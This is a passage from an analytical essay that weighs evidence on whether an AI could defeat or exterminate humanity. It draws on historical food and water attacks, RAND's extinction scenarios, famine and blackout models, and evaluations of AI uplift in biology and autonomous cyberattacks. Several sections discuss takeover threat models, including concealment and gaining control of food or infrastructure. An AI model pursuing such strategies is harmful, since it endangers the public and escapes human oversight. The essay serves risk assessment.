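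The Rhodesian case is the deadliest water attack that Brainard and Hunter found. Between 1978 and 1980, the white minority government allegedly contaminated the water of communities that supported insurgents. Here too the attacker was a state, acting against people in territory it at least partly controlled.

From 1962 to 1971, during the Vietnam War, American aircraft sprayed herbicide on farmland that planners believed was feeding communist guerrillas. Researchers at RAND concluded in 1967 that the guerrillas were still getting food, because they could take it from villagers. Civilians bore most of the loss and resented it. South Vietnam was importing American rice at the same time, so the United States was helping to replace the food it destroyed.

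Blockades have killed far more people than any known poisoning. The Allied blockade of Germany during and after the First World War contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths. So did Nigeria's blockade of Biafra, a breakaway state that surrendered in January 1970 after two and a half years of war. Leningrad never surrendered, although German and Finnish forces cut off most of its food from September 1941 to January 1944 and perhaps a third of the people trapped there died.

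Starvation can therefore help to defeat a country, but each of these blockades needed ships or soldiers to stop food from getting through, month after month. The blockades are good evidence that hunger kills on a vast scale, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could cause it without armed force.

### Accidents and crop failures

The mass poisoning in Iraq in 1971 and 1972 shows how much harm contaminated food can do when it comes from a source people trust. The Iraqi government imported seed grain for planting that had been treated with a mercury fungicide. Much of it arrived too late in the season, with warnings in languages that farmers couldn't read, and many families baked it into bread. Cases peaked early in 1972 and stopped by the end of March. The official death toll was 459, although some estimates are as much as ten times higher. No poisoner in Brainard and Hunter's inventory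 had access to a country's food on anything like this scale, yet even the highest estimate of deaths is less than one in every 2,000 Iraqis.

The Irish famine was far worse. A disease destroyed much of the potato crop from 1845 onwards, and about a million of Ireland's some 8.5 million people died. The same disease ruined potatoes on the continent, but most people there had more other food, and perhaps a tenth as many died. Government policy also mattered. Merchants kept exporting food from Ireland during the famine. In the summer of 1847 public soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, so relief on that scale was possible. The British government closed them that autumn and left most of the cost of relief to Irish ratepayers.

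In 1970 another plant disease destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop. It spread quickly because most farmers had planted closely related hybrids that were susceptible to it. Prices rose, but nobody starved, because the country had other grain and much of the maize was animal feed. Seed companies switched to resistant varieties, and the 1971 harvest set a record. Losing part of one crop in a rich country with alternatives is very different from losing the one crop that poor families live on.

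### Why most attacks fell short

| Case | What caused or sustained it | Deaths | Share of the population concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakam's bread poisoning, 1946 | About 50 people | None known | None of 12,000 intended victims |
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | Leaders of a commune with its own laboratory | None | None |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, 1990–1993 | A rich cult with thousands of members | None known | None |
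| Blockade of Germany, 1914–1919 | Allied navies, for more than four years | About 400,000 to 760,000 | About 1% |
| Siege of Leningrad, 1941–1944 | Two armies, for 872 days | 800,000 or more | Perhaps a third |
| Blockade of Biafra, 1967–1970 | Nigeria's armed forces, for two and a half years | About 500,000 to 2 million | Roughly 4–15% |
| Iraqi grain poisoning, 1971–1972 | A mistake in distributing seed | 459 officially, perhaps ten times more | Less than 0.05% |
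| Irish famine, 1845–1852 | Crop disease and inadequate relief | About 1 million | About 12% |
| American maize blight, 1970 | Crop disease | None | None |

The cases with very large death tolls lasted for years. In the blockades, armed forces kept food out. In Ireland, the government could have brought in more food or distributed more of what was there, but it didn't. The small groups worked quickly and in secret, and made at most a few thousand people ill.

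Drinking water is hard to poison, largely because there is so much of it. Brainard and Hunter attribute the low success rate of water attacks to heavy dilution and vague planning. People clearly drank contaminated water in only 35 of the 84 water incidents, whereas they swallowed the harmful substance in 140 of the 224 food incidents. Ordinary water treatment also removes or weakens many contaminants, whether or not anyone suspects an attack.

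Food attacks reached their victims more often but were usually small. Brainard and Hunter attribute 1,024 deaths to food supplied by volunteers, fellow believers, relatives or catering staff. Someone a group already trusts can kill many of its members, but one person can't gain that kind of trust from millions of strangers. Attacks on farms, manufacturers and shops were less successful, probably because the food industry has tightened its security, though companies may also have kept some incidents quiet.

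Identifying a poison quickly once people start to fall ill limits the damage, because doctors can treat it and officials can tell everyone else what to avoid. Growing varied crops also helps, since a disease that ruins one may not affect the others. Trade brings in food from unaffected places, but it can also spread contamination. In one case in the inventory, tainted food from China made 2,843 people ill in Japan, and investigators blamed a disgruntled factory worker.

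Problems within the attackers' organisations also hindered them. Aum's leaders had money and some scientific training, but they were impatient and ignored signs that their weapons didn't work. Secrecy made it hard for them to get expert help or test anything properly. Nakam had to rely on members who disagreed about whom it was right to kill.

### What a capable AI would change

Some attacks are missing from the historical evidence. Brainard and Hunter searched in English and often found only one report of an incident. They rated 31 per cent of the food incidents and 8 per cent of the water incidents as highly credible. Governments can also suppress evidence of their own crimes. Brazilian officials reportedly gave poisoned sugar to isolated indigenous communities between 1957 and 1965, and nobody recorded how many people died.

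Past incidents are also a weak guide to the risk of rare disasters. People clearly swallowed a harmful substance in 175 of the incidents that Brainard and Hunter collected, and none of those incidents killed thousands. If they were a fair sample of independent attempts, a common rule of thumb would put the chance of killing thousands in any one attempt at no more than about 3 ÷ 175, or 1.7 per cent. A risk of that size would still be serious if an attacker could make hundreds of attempts. The incidents also aren't a fair sample, because most poisoners never tried to kill thousands. Even killing thousands would fall far short of defeating humanity.

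Every attacker was also human, and a believer in Premise 2 can argue that a capable AI would escape the limits that did most to protect people. It could know more biology than Aum's scientists and notice when an experiment had failed. If it could run as many copies as Karnofsky imagines, it wouldn't depend on fifty volunteers with different consciences, and the copies could act everywhere at once. In nearly all of these cases, relief came, or could have come, from somewhere the disaster hadn't reached. South Vietnam could import rice from America because American fields were unharmed. If every exporting country lost its harvest in the same year, there would be much less food to send.

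A widely used AI might also start with better access than any past poisoner had. If governments let AI systems manage the purchase and distribution of food, those systems' position would be closer to the Iraqi government's in 1971 than to Nakam's. People would eat the food because it came from their usual supplier.

The usual reply is that intelligence doesn't reduce the amount of material needed to contaminate a reservoir. Contaminating the water of a thousand cities would take an AI about a thousand times as much material as contaminating one city's, and all of it would have to be made and moved. If people did this work, the AI would again depend on helpers who make mistakes, lose their nerve or talk to the police, and a larger operation would need more of them. Better planning could reduce these problems but not eliminate them. To starve a country by blockade, an AI would need to stop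 the ships and lorries carrying food, which has always taken armed force.

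## Scenario studies and models of disease, food supply and infrastructure

In most recorded disasters, some part of the world escaped and could have sent help. Researchers can't look up what would happen if disaster struck everywhere at once, so they use scenarios and computer models. They use some to test whether an attacker could succeed, and others to estimate how many people would survive a particular kind of damage, such as a ruined harvest or a failed power grid.

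### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team were sceptical about AI doom and about the value of putting a percentage on it, so they tried to work out in detail how an AI might kill everyone. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They didn't ask whether an AI would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

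They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate overheating of the planet, which they called malicious geoengineering. For each, they considered what an AI would have to do and what would stop it.

Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer thinks the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team also doubted that an AI could start such a war at present. According to the Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, they think strict safeguards prevent it, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

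Other experts are less confident that people would survive a nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a Lancet commission reviewed 17 threats to health in October 2026 and gave only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI "extinction potential" this century. The Lancet's accompanying editorial described the likelihood of both as low. RAND's finding leaves room for a small chance of extinction, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems.

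Disease worried the RAND team more. Vermeer writes that someone could probably engineer a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The AI would then face the difficulty of reaching communities that had cut themselves off. The team couldn't tell whether extinction by this route was likely, but couldn't rule it out. In their scenario, people carried out the attack, not an autonomous AI.

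Of the three scenarios, geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis, though it had the least to do with AI. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's description of it as "a true extinction threat", because enough heating would leave people nowhere to live. But the attacker would have to run a very large industrial operation and hide its purpose from everyone, and the team found it "unclear" what AI would contribute.

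From these cases the team drew up four requirements. To cause extinction, an AI would need:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement matters because an AI couldn't hunt for isolated survivors after its data centres had gone dark.

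Vermeer sums up the result by saying that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to kill everyone, but the study gives no probability. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario with a one in ten chance of working would be alarming, but it wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because it wouldn't be conclusive. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think the risk of extinction was far too high.

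### How many people a lethal disease would leave

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty of extinction with a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so:

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000 survivors

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of humanity to leave only 5,000 people.

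This calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If it reaches only a share *r* of the population and kills a share *d* of those it reaches, the number of survivors is:

8.2 billion × (1 − *r* × *d*)

If the disease is always fatal (*d* = 1) but misses one person in a thousand (*r* = 0.999), about 8.2 million people survive, ten times as many as in Vermeer's example. Making a disease deadlier does not affect the people it never reaches, which is why the RAND team paid so much attention to isolated communities.

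Humanity's chance of survival also depends on where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have 100 people left and a small town would have one. They would have no hospitals or electricity, and many would never find one another. If the survivors instead lived on a few remote islands, they would still have their families, boats and gardens. The species would be much more likely to survive in the second case, even with fewer people alive.

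The RAND study accepts that a much smaller population could be at high risk of dying out in a later natural disaster. Such a population would also be unable to fight, so the arithmetic addresses whether humanity could go extinct rather than whether it could be defeated.

### Whether defeat needs so many deaths

Critics of the RAND study argue that defeat takes far fewer deaths, and their example comes from the Second World War. German bombers attacked Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, killing perhaps 1,150 people, and the Dutch army surrendered almost at once. The Netherlands had about 9 million inhabitants:

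1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent, or about one person in 8,000

The critics argue that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only have to convince people that resistance is hopeless. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to cause human extinction, if it wanted to.

The Dutch had been fighting a German invasion for four days before the bombing of Rotterdam, and had lost about 2,000 soldiers. They surrendered because German troops already held much of the country and Germany had bombers ready and was threatening to attack Utrecht next. This was an open war, so the surrender doesn't support the view that an AI could win without one. It also depended on a Dutch commander who could order almost the whole country to stop fighting. Nobody could give that order for humanity, and Germany's other enemies fought on and eventually freed the Netherlands.

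A very high death toll doesn't always lead to defeat either. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but kingdoms survived, and England and France resumed their war. Medieval villages grew most of their own food, so a modern city might cope much worse with losses on that scale. Even so, whether a society is defeated depends at least as much on whether an opponent is in a position to take over as on how many people die.

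The critics also don't explain the hard part, which is how an AI would get control. They may be right that extinction would be easy after that.

Their other complaint is that a superintelligence needn't keep to the three methods RAND chose. The study does consider combinations, and says that a less lethal disease could still cause extinction if the attacker had another way to kill the survivors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* also argues against treating each danger separately, on the grounds that the risks come from how AI affects several fields at once. But an attacker that used several methods would need more access and have more to hide. Methods that nobody has thought of are a reason to be less confident in RAND's negative findings, but they can't be evidence that an attack would work, because nobody can examine them.

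*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a chain in which an AI causes real-world harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, a catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to recover. These stages help sort out what each side has established, because evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others. RAND's best evidence concerns the end of the chain and gives good reasons to think that some people would survive. The Dutch example shows that a country can lose long before that stage, but it offers little evidence of how an AI would start the chain without armed force. Models of food and electricity cover the middle of the chain by assuming a huge loss and estimating its effects on people.

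### What would follow a worldwide harvest failure

The best-known model of global famine comes from research on nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated in the journal Nature Food how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. They entered different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to simulate crops and fisheries, and compared the remaining food with what each country's population needed.

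In simulations by Xia and her colleagues, a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot reduced average calorie production from the main crops by about 7 per cent over the first five years. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes reduced it by about 90 per cent within a few years. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Famine would kill many more people than the explosions, mostly in countries that took no part in the fighting.

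Some of the assumptions behind these totals make the outcome look worse, and others make it look better. The model assumes that all international food trade stops, which worsens hunger in countries that import a lot. It also leaves out foods that people don't yet produce on a large scale. But it assumes that each country distributes its remaining food to keep as many people alive as possible, which is far more orderly than what happens in most famines.

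Even in the worst nuclear war scenario, well over a billion people survive, and Australia and New Zealand still have enough to eat. This fits RAND's view that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Whether such a war would count as humanity's defeat depends on what happened next. The survivors would have some working governments and could resist an opponent, although most of the countries with the strongest armed forces would be in ruins.

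Xia's results are good evidence that losing most of the world's food would be catastrophic, but the model doesn't cover how an AI could cause that loss without nuclear weapons. In the model, smoke from a nuclear war spreads around the planet and stays in the atmosphere for years, so it damages every major farming region in the same seasons. A crop disease usually attacks one crop or a few related ones, and a software failure would do most harm where farms depend on software. An attacker would have to combine many separate attacks to have the same effect on harvests.

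David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has spent more than a decade studying what people could eat if sunlight were blocked. In a 2014 book, he and Joshua Pearce argued that humanity could feed everyone even after losing nearly all its crops. They suggested growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning plant fibre into sugar and raising edible bacteria on natural gas. Later work by his colleagues added seaweed, cheap greenhouses in the tropics, and planting hardy crops where it had become too cold for the usual ones.

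These foods would take time to produce on a large scale. A 2024 study of seaweed farming after a nuclear war, co-authored by Denkenberger, estimated that farms could expand within about 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food demand. Part of that would go to animals and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it. The study estimates what is physically possible, but companies would have to build the farms quickly in the aftermath of a nuclear war, and nobody has tried anything like it.

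The plans for emergency food also assume that nobody is trying to stop them. Sugar from plant fibre needs factories and electricity, and seaweed farms need rope, boats and fuel. A hostile AI might attack the factories, though the same factories and power stations would probably be helping to keep it running. The estimates are therefore more reliable for accidents and natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, than for a continuing attack.

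### How long the world's grain would last

Until emergency foods became available, people would have to live on stored food and whatever they could still harvest. Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) allow a rough estimate of how long they could do so.

In November 2026 the FAO forecast a cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes for the year, and use of 2,971 million tonnes in the 2026/27 season, according to WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026). It expected stocks to grow by 17.2 million tonnes, or 1.8 per cent, by the end of the season. From this one can work out roughly how large they would be:

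17.2 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 956 million tonnes at the start

956 + 17 ≈ 973 million tonnes at the end

That is a little above the 947.2 million tonnes the FAO had forecast two months earlier (WAM, *Global maize, wheat and rice output projected to fall from record levels*, 2026). In December the FAO still put the 2026 harvest at about 3 billion tonnes (TNOnline, *Índice da FAO de preços de alimentos recua 1,3% em novembro*, 2026). Round figures of 970 million tonnes in store and 3,000 million tonnes from a normal harvest are close enough here.

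People directly eat a little over two-fifths of the world's cereals, about 1,250 million tonnes a year. Most of the rest feeds farm animals. The remainder goes into fuel and other industrial products, is kept for seed, or spoils.

Suppose that three-quarters of the next harvest fails, leaving 750 million tonnes, and that later harvests are just as bad. If people went on using grain as they do now, they would be short of 2,971 − 750 = 2,221 million tonnes a year. Stocks would cover that for:

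970 ÷ 2,221 = 0.44 years, or about 5 months

If governments immediately diverted all the grain that normally goes to animals and fuel, the shortfall would be only 1,250 − 750 = 500 million tonnes a year:

970 ÷ 500 = 1.94 years, or about 23 months

The same method gives the following results for other losses.

| Share of each harvest lost | Grain still harvested per year | How long stocks last with normal use | How long stocks last if people eat all the grain |
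|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 million tonnes | 8 months | No need to use them |
| 75% | 750 million tonnes | 5 months | 23 months |
| 90% | 300 million tonnes | 4 months | 12 months |
| 100% | None | 4 months | 9 months |

The world could in principle lose about 58 per cent of its cereals every year and still harvest as much as people now eat directly. After a loss of 90 per cent, about what Xia's worst case predicts for the main crops, stocks would last for roughly a year, which is about as long as the seaweed farms would need to expand.

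These results depend heavily on how fast people react. With three-quarters of the harvest gone, normal use would drain about 185 million tonnes of stocks a month, compared with 42 million if all the grain went to feeding people. Each month of delay would therefore use up stocks that could have lasted more than four months. Governments would have to tell farmers to slaughter most of their animals while the shops were still full, before anyone could be sure how bad the harvest would be.

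The calculation also leaves out several things that would make matters worse. Farmers need to keep some grain as seed for the next crop, and some always spoils. People who lost their meat, milk and eggs would need more cereals to replace them, although the slaughtered animals would feed them for a while. Whatever ruined the cereals would probably damage vegetables, fruit and oil crops as well.

Above all, it treats the world's grain as a single shared stock, when China probably holds about half of all cereal stocks. Part of the rise in stocks expected in 2026/27 is wheat that has piled up in Russia and Ukraine because of disrupted exports. World trade in cereals is about 508 million tonnes a year, or 17 per cent of total use, and the countries that depend most on imports would be in danger first.

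Governments might stop the food trade themselves. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own people. Importers rushed to buy what was left, and the world price roughly tripled within months, even though the rice harvest had been good. Panic can therefore cause a shortage even when food is plentiful, and it would probably do much more damage after a real loss of food.

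People can also go hungry when the world has plenty of grain. WAM's *Aggregate cereal production among LIFDCs forecast at 126.5 million tonnes in 2026* (2026) reports that 41 countries and territories needed outside help with food in November 2026, mainly because of conflict, in a year with the second-largest cereal harvest on record. The 23 months in the example are best read as an upper limit that would require almost perfect sharing of food. Without such sharing, some people would starve within weeks while others had enough for years.

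### If the electricity stayed off

Sharing food over long distances depends on electricity, which powers refrigerators, payments, communications and the pumps that deliver fuel and water. Some American officials and campaigners have claimed that if the whole United States lost power for a year, up to 90 per cent of the population would die.

The figure became well known after a July 2008 congressional hearing on nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel in which nine-tenths of Americans die within a year of such an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the subject, replied that it was in the correct range. He reasoned that without modern infrastructure the country would return to a rural economy, which could probably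 support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

This is a rough historical comparison, not a model, and the result depends on the year chosen. The United States had about 30 million people in 1860. In 1900 it had 76 million, although very few homes had electricity and farmers ploughed with horses. Using 1900 instead would suggest that a quarter of the population could survive. Americans now have better seeds and more medical knowledge than in 1900, but they don't have the horses or the millions of farmers who knew how to work with them. Graham himself said there was no experience of such a loss to go on.

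Real blackouts have been far less deadly, but they have also been much smaller. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the last homes got it back about 11 months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died over the following six months than normal. That is about 0.09 per cent of the island's 3.3 million people, and some of the deaths were caused by other effects of the storm. A Harvard-led team estimated about 4,600 deaths, or 0.14 per cent of the population.

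Puerto Rico got fuel, food, generators and repair crews from outside, and many places had some power again within weeks. A whole continent without electricity would get much less help. The death rate for a year-long national blackout is therefore probably between a tenth of one per cent and 90 per cent, but neither figure is a good estimate. Much would depend on whether people could restore water, fuel and food deliveries in the first few weeks, even if homes still had no power.

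Experts also disagree about whether a blackout could last that long. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American power companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out several states but probably not the whole country. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. An AI might be more skilled than those hackers, and might attack many places at once or keep attacking during repairs. But keeping a grid off is much harder than switching it off, because engineers can work around faulty software and would try to do so wherever the power was out.

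Official planners have begun to imagine attacks of this kind. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants advised a fictional American president after a cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces. Because the exercise assumed the agents would succeed, it isn't evidence that such a crisis could happen, though it can help governments prepare for one.

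Denkenberger and colleagues have modelled how a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would affect farming, a scenario similar to Smith's fear of farm machines that stop. In a 2024 study led by Jessica Moersdorf, they estimated how much yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. In their model, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers could still ration their supplies, and by 35 to 48 per cent once those ran out. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to three-quarters of their harvest, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

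If harvests of all cereals fell by 48 per cent, the world would still produce about 1,560 million tonnes a year, more than the 1,250 million that people now eat directly. So there might be enough grain for everyone even if every tractor stopped. But much of it would be in the countryside, and people in cities would have no easy way to get it. The study estimates what farmers could grow, but doesn't cover how anyone would move or store the grain without fuel and electricity.

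## Tests of what current AI systems could contribute

The models of famine and blackouts assume the damage has already happened, so they can't show whether an AI could cause it. Other researchers test this by giving AI systems, or people who use them, small pieces of the work an attack would involve. They mostly use four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What it measures | What it usually leaves out |
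|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Give a model problems with known answers and compare its score with experts' scores | Knowledge, and skill at work done on a computer | Physical work, and whether a beginner could use the answers |
| Randomised trials of novices | Divide beginners at random into a group with AI and a group without it | Uplift | Trained people, and AI systems that work alone |
| Simulated networks | Let a model attack an imitation of an organisation's computers | Ability to carry out a long attack without help | Defenders who respond |
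| Threshold assessments | Compare all of a developer's evidence about its model with a danger level it has defined | Whether the model needs stronger safeguards | Checks by outsiders |

### Biology on a computer

AI systems do well at biology tasks done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents, meaning they use software tools and work through several steps by themselves. The leading models matched or beat human experts.

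Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether this skill helps beginners. On eight sets of computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets the experts had done. The AI systems often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Trials that measure how much AI helps people can therefore understate what an AI could do at a computer by itself.

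High scores on question sets have also become less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains have come mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Only one large trial has examined whether success on those tasks would carry over to a laboratory.

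### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no technical instruction. A random half could use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other half could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The companies' automatic filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so the filters can't explain the results.

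The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent):

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

People with AI were about four-fifths as likely to finish, but nine finishers are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The tasks were much harder than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

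Results on the separate tasks were somewhat better for AI, with the AI group having the higher success rate on four of the five. On one task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might lower a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

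Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but the trial can't rule out a twofold effect, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

The participants' opinions suggest that the AI was less useful than outsiders imagine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

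### Whether newer models would do better

The participants used mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended. The result is therefore evidence about systems that their makers have since replaced several times.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on an early part of one task that required only a computer, choosing materials and a method. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this point as choosing correctly. As only 12 of the 60 completed the task, it looked as though most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that 27 had actually used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded:

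12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 per cent

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 per cent

The hands-on work may therefore have been about half the obstacle it first appeared to be. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case the true figure for beginners in general is lower. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. This seems likely for the part done on a computer, but we can't tell from better advice about materials whether AI would help people with work done by hand.

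Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, perhaps partly because such trials take so long. According to METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developing a leading question set costs about as much, but AI companies release new models much faster than anyone can organise a trial like this.

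Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller and weaker test, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The novices did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, but those are reasons to draw no conclusion. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

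Even if AI greatly improved novices' success in the laboratory, the danger might rise by less than that improvement suggests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Presumably they see a lack of laboratory skill as one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

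### Attacks on simulated networks

Computer attacks are easier to test, because an entire attack can be carried out in a simulation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, built an imitation of a small company's network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of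 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's ability. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent. The rise from three to six could be partly luck, but the improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed the simulation that its predecessor had failed to finish. The improvement also fits a longer trend. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both of these models then exceeded that trend.

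AISI made these attacks easier than real ones in several ways. It directed the models to attack and started them off with access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters a great deal for anyone who tries more than once. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten will work is:

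1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 per cent

A real company might notice the first failed attempt and make the other nine harder. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans to run simulations with active defenders.

Disabling real infrastructure also takes more than control of a network, because engineers can run some of the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. An AI that wanted to starve a country would have to succeed almost everywhere. If it attacked a hundred networks and succeeded six times in ten, about forty would still work and could support the rest.

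An AI that had killed everyone would have to run infrastructure without people, which is harder still. A success rate of six in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try many targets, but it would be far too low for running a power grid. AISI's simulations don't test whether an AI could run infrastructure without people.

### The danger levels that developers set

AI companies also publish how dangerous they judge their own models to be. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also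 treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

The company treats a model as CB-1 partly as a precaution, since the classification determines which protections it applies. The classification doesn't mean anyone has seen a beginner make a weapon with the model's help, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 trial. CB-2 matters more for the claim that an AI could defeat humanity, because RAND's extinction scenario involved an engineered disease that killed nearly everyone it infected, and people have lived through epidemics of existing diseases.

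OpenAI has gone further on hacking. It rated its earlier models no higher than "High". Then on 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had said in August that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown security flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
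- It can devise new kinds of attack on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test that uses known security flaws, but its training data may have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a new version from more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than the previous model. In the expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is much harder than attacking an undefended imitation of a company network. But the examples OpenAI published concern common software, and none involves a power grid or a water supply.

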